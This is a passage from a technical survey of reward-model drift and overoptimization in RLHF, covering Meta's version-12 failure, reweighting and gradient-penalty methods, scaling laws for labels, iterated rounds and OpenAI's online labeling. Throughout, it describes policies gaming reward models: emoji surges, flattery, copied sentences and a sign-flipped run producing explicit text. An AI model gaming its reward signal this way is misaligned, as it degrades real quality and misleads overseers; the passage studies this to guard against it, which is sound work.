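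Drift can ruin a reward model, but the damage depends on the task and on the direction in which the policy changes. The Meta figures measure the combined effect of a month of changes to the policy, the users and the labeling. A developer has to cope with that combined effect, but it overstates the effect of the policy's changes alone.

### The failure of version 12

Before releasing a version, Meta's team computed its reward-model win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred its responses to the previous version's on the same prompts. Successful versions typically scored between 50% and 65% on user traffic. Version 12 scored 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from contractors, researchers and content specialists. In its A/B test, engagement breadth barely changed (up 0.05%) and engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

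Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy toward responses that the reward model could not score reliably, and that the policy had overfitted to the kind of user traffic that the reward model's labels came from. The gap between the two win rates was a warning sign, and measuring it required no new labels.

One visible symptom was a surge in emojis, but the reward model was probably not the only cause. Emoji use had also spiked in version 11, which raised engagement depth by 18.2%. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

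After version 12, the team set a ceiling of 65% for the reward-model win rate, with 60% as the ideal. The next three versions stayed below the ceiling and engagement gains resumed, including 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth for version 14. The evidence for 65% is thin because it comes from one failure in eight releases, the team changed its annotation guidelines and data mix at the same time, and another passage of the same report gives the limit as 70%.

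The ceiling limits how far one version can move from the previous one, but many small steps can add up to a large one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which converts score gaps into win probabilities, if five successive versions each won 60% of the time against the one before, the fifth would win 88% of the time against the original. The ceiling therefore makes sense only if new labels keep arriving between versions.

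### Fresh prompts and free reactions

Meta also tested whether the prompts used in reinforcement learning need to be recent. It trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth.

This supports using fresh prompts but doesn't show that fresh labels help. Each prompt is a partial conversation that contains earlier replies by a Meta model, and training changes only the final response. Old prompts train the policy to continue conversations that its current version would not have had. They may also teach it an outdated style, since the policy tends to imitate earlier turns.

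User reactions always concern the deployed policy, so using them to train reward models might reduce drift. Models that predicted a thumbs-up or whether the user would continue the conversation mostly agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues did not use these models in reinforcement learning because they expected the policy to exploit the models' biases.

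Users often gave no reaction to a useful clarifying question and then a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model that predicted thumbs-up scored long answers higher than questions. Many also clicked thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common, which rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied by type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the topic without assessing the response. It could also use signs of how satisfied the user had been earlier in the chat. The team used the predictions only as an extra score when choosing responses for the policy to imitate.

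Even an up-to-date reaction can be a poor label. Fresh judgments help with drift only if they measure what the developer wants.

### Giving old labels new weights

The direct way to correct drift is to label the current policy's outputs. This is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make better use of the labels they already have.

In their 2025 paper, Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. For a comparison in which the overseer preferred response y₁ to response y₂, the weight is

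$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where π is the current policy and π₀ the policy that wrote the labeled responses. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the first response and twice as likely to write the second, the comparison counts six times. With enough data, this gives the reward model that fitting on the current policy's own responses would have given.

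The number of labels needed grows roughly with the square of the largest weight, because the error bound in the paper is proportional to that weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the same guarantee takes about a hundred times as many labels. Weights become very large for language models because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in two 50-token responses becomes 10% more likely, the weight on their comparison is about 13,800. With weights this large, a few comparisons largely determine the fitted reward model.

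To prevent this, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. Nearly all comparisons then have about the same weight in training the reward model, so the method in the experiments was much weaker than the one in the theory.

The researchers trained small language models to summarize Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to compare the outputs with reference summaries. They paused every 100,000 samples to refit the reward model, and moved the KL penalty's reference point so that the penalty kept the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original one. Over three repetitions with a 1-billion-parameter model, the average win rate was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for standard training. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points. Refitting added 19% to the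 running time.

These runs had 300,000 policy samples and 278,496 labeled pairs, or about 1.1 samples per label. Even at this low ratio, standard training fell well short of the quality it could have reached.

Most of the gain came from moving the reference point. In a single test run, standard training reached 59.6%, moving the reference without refitting the reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Refitting therefore accounts for about 4 of the 12 points, and even those may not come from the weights. A refitted reward model makes somewhat different errors, which could by itself stop the policy from exploiting the old ones, and refitting without weights was not tested. The method was also not compared with labeling new outputs, which would have been easy because the gold reward model could have supplied the labels. It is therefore unknown how much of the loss from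 drift the method recovers.

Weighting also cannot supply judgments on kinds of responses that are missing from the labels, even with better settings. It only changes how much existing labels count, for example by emphasizing labeled responses that have become more common.

### Keeping the policy where the reward model works

The 2026 paper by Ackermann and colleagues changes how the policy is updated without changing the reward model. If two nearly identical responses get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, since true quality rarely changes so abruptly. A policy that settles on a narrow peak in the score is therefore likely to be exploiting an error. To steer training toward broad plateaus, the method penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected score changes with the policy's parameters.

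A 3-billion-parameter policy on a chatbot task had a win rate of 44.2% without a penalty, 52.8% with a tuned KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. For two smaller policies, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by only 1.6 points. The gradient penalty helped most with weaker reward models.

The paper also tested moving the KL reference point at regular intervals without changing the reward model. On the summarization task, this raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. This result supports the earlier finding that much of the benefit comes from how the policy moves.

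Neither technique detects an error that is the same everywhere. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, its scores have no narrow peak for the gradient penalty to steer the policy away from. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty could even move a policy toward a flat region where the scores are wrong.

### Letting the models supply their own comparisons

Other methods update the reward model on the policy's new responses without collecting labels for them. An early one, *MetaRM* (2024), keeps the reward model accurate on the original comparisons while training it to spread out its scores for new responses. This restores a training signal when the scores have become nearly equal, but gives no evidence about which response is better. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes adapting the reward model to the latest policy's unlabeled responses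 throughout training, which improved the true reward faster than keeping the reward model fixed.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal values the policy computes while processing a response. After each batch, they take the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, assume the higher-scoring one is better, and update a small part of the reward model on that pair. On summarization, the policy's win rate was 75.3% with a fixed reward model and 81.6% with this method. Updating the reward model on its own rankings without the hidden states lowered the win rate to 66.9%.

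Their reward model's accuracy also rose, from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. But they measured this on a fixed public test set rather than on the trained policy's responses, so the increase is not direct evidence that the method corrects for drift.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder assumption that a newly trained policy generally gives better answers than the old one. After each round of policy training, the method pairs the two policies' answers to the same prompt, discards pairs in which the existing reward model strongly prefers the old answer, and trains the reward model to prefer the new answer in the rest. The resulting chat model won 54.1% of comparisons on a benchmark that adjusts for answer length, with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 47.2% for a similar procedure with a fixed reward model.

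This works only if training has improved the policy. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, training on the new pairs reinforces the reward model's preference for the exploit, and the filter cannot catch the mistake because it relies on the same scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other without outside evidence can converge on shared shortcuts. Meta's version 12 would have produced misleading pairs of this kind, because its reward model scored the new responses higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic while engagement depth fell.

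## How label numbers and label rounds limit optimization

To train a policy further without losing quality, a developer can collect more labels before training or pause training to collect new ones. Most estimates of how much either option helps go back to 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, who measured how far optimization could go before true quality fell.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judges, which they called the gold reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of these labels for testing and used the rest to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one and recorded the gold model's scores for the policy's responses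 during optimization.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

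where the logarithm is natural. The score is 0 for the starting policy, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

The coefficient α sets how quickly true quality rises at first, and random errors in the reward model's scores lower α. The coefficient β sets how fast quality falls behind as the policy moves. The researchers attribute β mostly to the reward model's failures on responses unlike those it was trained on.

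The formula has no theoretical basis. The researchers tried several forms and kept the one that extrapolated best, although they note that it probably fails very near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The curve for best-of-n sampling, d(α − βd), has stronger support. They chose it using data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

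### Where true quality peaks

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At that distance, log d\* equals α/β − 1, so the bracket in the formula reduces to β and the peak height is βd\*.

If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 standard deviations when d\* = e (about 2.72, or a KL divergence of 7.4). By d = 4 the score has fallen to 1.23, and at d = 7.39 (a KL divergence of 55) it is back to zero, so the policy is no better than before training.

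Stopping too late loses more of the gain than stopping too early by the same factor. At a fraction f of the peak distance, the policy has f(1 − log f) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are. That is 85% at half the peak distance and 61% at twice the peak distance.

Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak because β is in an exponent. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20 and raises its height to 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β, while α stayed about the same for all sizes.

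### More labels in a single round

More labels also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Beyond that point they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the small datasets had given the reward models too few training steps. They made four passes over 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as one pass over 8,000. The table shows the reward model's loss on held-out comparisons, where pure guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

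| Training data | Passes | Held-out loss | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The extra training passes over the same labels did not change the gold score of the optimized outputs, while four times as many labels raised it substantially. So a developer cannot make up for a shortage of labels by training longer on the existing ones.

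The figure of 2,000 is probably specific to this setup. Larger reward models did not need fewer labels here to start improving, though one would expect them to, since they have learned more before seeing any labels. The researchers mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this one. More recent experiments have also found useful learning from smaller datasets.

### A law for the number of labels

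Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of labels. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula for the height of the peak, derived from a simple model of selection.

Suppose the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is then, on average, about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses, of which some fraction p are suitable answers to a new prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so they cannot lead the policy to anything better than the best of those 2pM. A policy held to a KL divergence of K also cannot gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information. Together these limits give

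$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

With p = 1, the limit from labels is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as many labels raises the limit by 38%.

The formula also implies how far to train the policy, since the KL divergence should grow in line with log(pM). With less divergence, the labels could have supported more improvement, and with more, the policy risks exploiting errors. Doubling the number of labels therefore justifies only about 0.7 (log 2) more KL divergence, whether the developer starts with a thousand labels or a million.

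Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the best gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach for each size. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The curve still fit well after added noise reversed about a third of the labels.

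On this curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000, and each doubling adds slightly less than the one before. A logarithm, in which every doubling adds the same amount, fit the smallest reward model almost equally well (99.0%), but the square root of the logarithm fit the two larger ones better. The difference between the two curves hardly matters when planning how many labels to collect.

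Three of the ten training sets behind the curve had about 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and the smooth fit makes a threshold like the one in the 2022 experiments unlikely. The newer reward models started from much better language models, which may be why they needed fewer labels to begin learning.

The search stopped at 8,192 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8, so the curve understates the value of labels in the largest datasets if the reward models trained on them would have kept improving beyond that point. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy; they only selected among the starting policy's responses, by taking the best or reweighting them. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the rule of 0.7 per doubling does not directly apply to it.

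### The formula for several rounds

All these results describe a reward model trained once. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training in several rounds, with fresh labels in each, but did not test this experimentally.

Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and follows the original curve from its beginning, where it is steepest. Adding up the rounds gives

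$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Using k rounds adds βd log k to the gain from a single round over the same distance. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds βd log 2, so going from four rounds to eight adds as much as going from one to two. The α term doesn't change, so new rounds reduce only the losses from moving away from the labeled responses, not the effect of random errors in the scores.

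If the policy may also travel further, each round can go all the way to its own peak. The total distance is then kd\* and the final score kβd\*, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. KL divergence is the square of distance, so it grows with the square of k. For α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives these scores:

| Rounds | Score at a fixed distance of 2.72 | Score if every round goes to its peak | KL divergence if every round goes to its peak |
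|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 2.72 | 30 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 5.44 | 118 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 10.87 | 473 |

The proportional growth must stop somewhere, because an improvement of almost eleven standard deviations in a policy's average response is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues derive this growth by assuming that α and β stay constant from round to round and that distances add up. They base the second assumption on how KL divergence grew within single training runs. They expect the formula to break down when rounds become very short.

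The predicted benefit of short rounds comes from the very start of the curve, where the fit is least reliable. If the slope at zero were infinite, splitting training into ever shorter rounds would raise the score without limit. If the true slope there is a finite number s, the score at distance d cannot exceed sd, no matter how many rounds there are.

The selection model of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the limit grows more slowly. With a constant number of labels per round, eight rounds use eight times as many labels as one, which raises the limit only slightly in that model. But their theory assumes that the compared pairs are fixed in advance, and they leave labels collected in response to earlier results for future work. The theory also treats the quality of each response as independent of all others, whereas a trained policy can build on a good response to write a better one.

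### Dividing a fixed number of labels

Keeping the coefficients constant also assumes that every round has as many labels as the first, because the coefficients depend on the number of labels. The formula applies only if each round's reward model is as good on the new policy's responses as the first one was on the original responses. If the first round used 90,000 labels, eight rounds would need 720,000. The formula therefore describes the benefit of both buying more labels and timing them better.

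A team with a fixed budget has to weigh the two against each other. Suppose it splits its labels over k rounds, and the smaller number per round lowers α to α′ but leaves β alone. The split scores higher than a single round if

$$\alpha - \alpha' < \beta \log k$$

With β = 0.5, two rounds are better than one if halving the labels per round lowers α by less than 0.35, and four rounds are better than one if quartering them lowers α by less than 0.69. These thresholds are the same whether the total distance is fixed or free.

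How much α falls depends on the label budget. In the 2022 experiments, a reward model trained on 2,000 labels beat guessing by less than a fifth as much as one trained on 8,000. If α fell in the same proportion, from 1 to 0.18, splitting 8,000 labels into four rounds would do worse than using them all at once. With 400,000 labels, each of the four rounds would still have 100,000, and the loss from splitting would probably be small. Extra rounds are therefore riskiest when labels are scarce, as expert judgments are.

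Keeping the old labels reduces the drawback, since the last reward model can then train on the whole label budget. How much this helps depends on how useful the old labels remain, which the formula does not cover.

### Four rounds in an experiment

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports experiments with the rounds that the formula describes. The policy had 410 million parameters, the standard reward model 70 million and the gold reward model 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers retrained the standard reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated nearly every configuration eight times with different random seeds.

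The published settings imply about 48,000 policy samples per round. That is 48 samples per label in the first round, and 12 per label in the fourth round if the reward model trains on all 4,000 labels collected by then.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the training labels. They could pool all the labels so far, keep only the latest 1,000, or draw 1,000 in equal shares from all the rounds. In this comparison the policy restarted from its original version in every round. They report the outcome as curves of gold score against KL divergence:

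| Policy | Labels behind the reward model | Gold score at a KL divergence of 50–200 | Gold score above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | Below the fourth-round policies | Falls below zero |
| Fourth round, latest labels only | 1,000 | Below pooling | Stays positive |
| Fourth round, equal shares | 1,000 | Slightly above latest only | Stays positive |
| Fourth round, all labels pooled | 4,000 | Highest | Stays positive |

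Pooling was already ahead in the second round. Meta's CharacterFlywheel team also pooled its labels.

The pooled reward model had four times as many labels as the one trained on only the latest labels, so comparing them mixes the effect of label number with that of freshness. With the same number of labels, a mixture of old and new did slightly better than the newest alone, so freshness by itself gave no advantage within the fourth round. This may be because a policy that restarts from its original version first writes responses like those in round one, which the old labels cover.

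But it did matter which round the labels came from. The first-round reward model and the round-four reward model trained only on the latest labels each had 1,000 labels, yet only the first-round policy collapsed at high KL divergence. The later labels were for responses from a policy that had already changed, so they covered some of the responses on which the first reward model failed.

Gains shrank with each round and, for most methods, leveled off after the third. This rules out growth in proportion to the number of rounds, at least in this setup. The results are compatible with the logarithmic version, in which the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, but they don't confirm it. The policy restarted each round, so its distances did not add up as the formula assumes, and in the pooled case the growing number of labels could also explain the shrinking gains.

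Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every configuration. With pooled labels, the gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores, since a few very high scores can influence training without changing the average much. In every round, the difference between the two distributions grew again at high KL divergence, most quickly in the first round.

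### Continuing from a damaged policy

The k-round formula assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. When Wolf and colleagues did this, they got their worst results. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The reward models in these runs trained on equal shares of labels from all the rounds. When the policy instead restarted from its original version each round, with labels chosen the same way, it improved in every round.

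So a better reward model did not repair a policy that a worse one had damaged. The researchers attribute this to a loss of entropy: long optimization had left the policy with little variety in its responses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces, so accurate scores help little if the policy has almost stopped writing good answers.

A compromise is to start each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. This improved the average result from round to round but did not recover the runs with the worst overoptimization. It worked better with a 160-million-parameter reward model. Wolf and colleagues suspect that it would eventually match or overtake full restarts, which discard everything the policy has learned.

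These failures do not show that continuing from the previous policy is always a mistake, because the experiment ran for 6,000 steps regardless of the gold score, while the formula assumes that every round ends at or before its peak. On the 2022 curve, a policy that goes to 2.7 times the peak distance loses its whole gain, and the next round starts from that policy. In practice, developers have no gold reward model with which to find the peak, so they face the same danger unless they stop early or check the policy against human judgments before continuing.

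Wolf and colleagues also tested alternatives to pooling the labels, because training on an ever larger set takes longer. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, averaged the models' parameters, or used the lowest score any model gave. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters did about as well as using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

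### When new labels reinforce old errors

Retraining can also make α and β worse from one round to the next. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies the case where the policy generates all the responses used to train the next reward model, so the policy partly determines its own future reward.

They work out what a policy would do if it took this influence into account. Its true objective would be the current score plus a second term for the effect of its responses on the next reward model. For an overrated response, the second term is a penalty, because people will label the response and its score will drop. Standard reinforcement learning omits this term, so it trains the policy toward the overrated response based on its current score.

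Retraining does not always fix the error, because a reward model has limited capacity. When the policy concentrates on a narrow set of responses, the retrained reward model fits those and may become less accurate elsewhere. The next policy can then exploit the new errors. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting downward spiral alignment collapse. In their tests with small networks, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

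They propose adding an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective as a penalty. The penalty prevented collapse in their small simulations, and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model it gave better responses than standard iterated training.

Wolf and colleagues' reward models became more accurate every round, the opposite of a spiral. Their most reliable setup pooled labels across rounds, which kept early responses in the training data, and restarted the policy, which prevented it from progressively narrowing. A developer who keeps only the latest labels and continues from the latest policy lacks both safeguards.

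### More policy samples from the same labels

The experiments so far vary the labels, but a developer can also keep the labels fixed and draw more samples from the policy, which raises the amortization ratio. Hou, Du and colleagues did this in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) with GLM models of 9 to 200 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics and code.

Training used more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's score rose throughout, but results on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly at first and then barely changed. Most of the benefit of sampling several responses per prompt came from going from one response to four, and 16 responses gave clearly worse results on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality.

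The average over five benchmarks shows how little the additional samples were worth. The starting policy scored 50.7.

| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model, trained on the same data, did better with 4 responses per prompt than the smaller one did with 16. On AlignBench, however, the smaller reward model did better, perhaps because the larger one fitted more of the noise in human preferences.

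More data for the reward model did help. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on worked solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions, with each solution marked right or wrong, and tested how well the models picked the best of 64 new solutions. For the same total number of solutions, many questions with a few solutions each worked better than few questions with many. With 55,000 solutions, for example, 5 for each of 11,000 questions gave a better reward model than 40 for each of 1,375. Performance rose almost linearly as the number of questions grew eightfold, but that range is too short to tell whether the growth would slow down, as it did for Aouad and colleagues over a 500-fold range. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their curve is for the more productive way to add labels.

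Those gains may shrink once reinforcement learning begins. In the same experiments, training a policy improved responses much less than using the same reward model to pick the best of several. Aouad and colleagues measured the value of labels without training a policy, so their results could overstate how much a trained policy would gain from more labels.

Prompts can also limit optimization. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance. The paper's explanation is that good prompts are scarce, so a larger selection includes more poor ones.

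Larger policies gained less from a given reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues measured an average gain of 4.4% on reasoning tasks for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had earlier compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one started better and improved less. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, so it did not overoptimize sooner.

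## When fresh labels are collected

The k-round formula estimates how much extra rounds of labels help, but not when to collect them. Developers have collected labels in one batch before training, on a schedule tied to the number of policy samples, or in weekly or monthly batches. They could also wait until a measurement shows that the reward model is getting worse. The choice depends at least as much on when overseers are available as on how fast the policy changes.

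### One batch before training

In the simplest schedule, overseers compare responses from the starting policy, and engineers fit the reward model once and keep it fixed for the whole run. This lets them finish and check each step before starting the next. The risk is policy drift, which led to the endless Pong volleys in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

Developers can skip even that batch if they use someone else's reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training a language model, describes reinforcement learning against the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, with no new human annotation. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores the policy's responses, but it was trained only on labels for other responses.

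### A schedule tied to policy samples

OpenAI's 2019 project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared a single batch ("offline" collection) with labels that kept arriving during training ("online" collection). In the online runs, the number of labels the team required before policy sample n was

$$l(n) = L_0 + (L - L_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^2\right]$$

where L₀ is the number of labels collected before training, L the final number and N the length of the run, 2 million samples. Setting L₀ equal to L gives the offline case.

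At the halfway point the squared term is one quarter, so three quarters of the later labels have arrived. Under this schedule, a team that collects 10,000 labels before training and wants 60,000 in total needs 31,875 after a quarter of the run, 47,500 at the halfway point and 59,500 after 90%. The labeling rate falls linearly from one label per 20 samples to zero. Collecting more labels early makes sense because an early label can influence the rest of the run, while one that arrives near the end affects only a few updates.

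The software paused reinforcement learning whenever labels fell behind schedule, and it kept at least 1,000 questions waiting so workers never ran out. In the example, those 1,000 questions correspond to 20,000 policy samples at the start and 40,000 at the halfway point, so even "online" labels lagged the current policy by 1% or 2% of the run.

The team trained the reward model before the first policy sample and retrained it 19 times during the run. Each time, they started from the original language model and made one pass over all the labels collected so far. They spaced the retrainings evenly by number of labels, which put most of them early in the run. If the retrainings divided the later labels into 20 equal parts, the first came after about 51,000 samples, the fifteenth at the halfway point and the last at about 1.55 million. The reward model then stayed fixed for the final 450,000 samples.

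The team collected some labels at a constant rate throughout the run instead. For these, workers chose the best of four responses, two from the starting policy and two from the current one. The team used the labels to track how often workers chose a response from the current policy, then added them to the reward model's training data.

### What online labels changed

Workers then compared the outputs of policies trained with online and offline labels:

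| Task | Labels for each policy | How often workers preferred the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful book continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vividly descriptive book continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) | 60,000 | 64% or 71% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper gives two figures for the Reddit summaries, 71% in its introduction and 64% in its results. The 64% figure is safer to use because the paper describes the test behind it, in which three workers voted on each of 1,024 posts.

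Chance differences between training runs could explain part of this advantage. On Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against an online policy with 30,000. Doubling the labels should not make a policy worse, so chance can apparently move a result ten points or more from an even split. The online policy's advantage in summarization is not much larger, at 14 and 15 points above an even split. On news articles, the online policy also scored 3 points higher on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, but the researchers warn that this gap may be mostly noise. On Reddit posts, the online and offline policies' ROUGE scores were almost equal. When the researchers read the summaries themselves, they found that the offline policy's were often inaccurate.

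If the difference is real, the style tasks probably needed no fresh labels because they were easy to learn. Policies trained with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels performed about equally well, and earlier research had shown that language models can learn to recognize positive sentiment from very few examples. A reward model that can recognize cheerful text is likely to remain accurate when the policy writes more of it. The team also adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the style policies at a KL divergence of 6 or 10 from the starting policy.

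The starting summarization policy copied the first three words of a news article in 10% of its summaries, and the online policy did so in 78%. On Reddit posts, the share rose from 1% to 28%. Labels on the starting policy's summaries would have included few examples of this copying, so a reward model trained only on those labels would have had little evidence about how to score it.

The online policies ended up copying whole sentences most of the time. Workers were told to penalize inaccuracy but were not told to penalize copying, and copied sentences are easy to check. Copying made the summaries more truthful. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, up from 6 of 30 for the starting policy. But workers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the workers were not judging what the researchers cared about.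 The same workforce labeled the training data and judged the results, so the 64% shows that online labels fitted the policy better to the workers' preferences, but it is weaker evidence that the summaries improved by the researchers' standards.

### Why OpenAI returned to batches

The researchers concluded that online collection was necessary for the best summarization results, but they planned to collect labels in batches in future. Their system ran labeling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning together, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run. They often had to switch back to offline collection to find the bug.

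Quality control also suffered. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, some of that worker's answers might already have trained the reward model. The company also mixed in test questions with known answers, but it had built them from the starting policy's responses, so they became distinguishable from the real questions as the policy changed.

In one run, a code change had reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward fluent text that workers would rate as badly as possible. Workers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to stop training.

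The researchers had expected online collection to be essential, so they collected the offline labels under the same time pressure as the online ones. The offline policies therefore didn't benefit from the extra checking that a slower timetable allows, and the experiment may understate how well collecting labels in batches can work.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI team alternated between sending large batches to labelers and retraining the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

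### Which policies the labels described

The published counts for that project show how much of a dataset collected in batches involves policies trained with reinforcement learning. The team trained four successive generations of reward models, each on a larger set of labels. The table divides each set into comparisons with at least one summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, those with a best-of-n summary but none from such a policy, and the rest. The last row uses the counts that Huang and colleagues give for the larger dataset OpenAI released.

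| Training set | Comparisons | Only supervised models or human-written summaries | Best-of-n but no reinforcement learning | Reinforcement-learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 10,790 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 41,914 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Third | 47,145 | 80.9% | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 62.8% | 14.5% | 22.7% |
| Released training data | 92,858 | 67.5% | 11.8% | 20.6% |

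Only about a fifth of the labels involved policies trained with reinforcement learning, and those labels came late. Of the 17,564 comparisons added for the fourth reward model, 69% included a summary from such a policy. The team had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from and wrote that a simpler approach would probably have worked too.

A fifth may have been enough because overseers had already judged summaries by a policy about as far from the starting policy as the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy would go. Nearly 8,300 of the labels in that fifth compared two summaries by the same reinforcement-learned policy, one of two whose KL divergences from the starting policy were 9.4 and 19.0. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended at 18. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at 14, but none of the training labels covered summaries by a reinforcement-learned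 policy of that size.

The team collected some labels on older models to see whether the labelers' standards were changing. In most batches, they repeated comparisons between the starting policy and human-written summaries, and the result stayed roughly constant. This check can distinguish a change in the labelers from a change in the policy, which Meta's monthly accuracy figures could not.

### Weekly rounds

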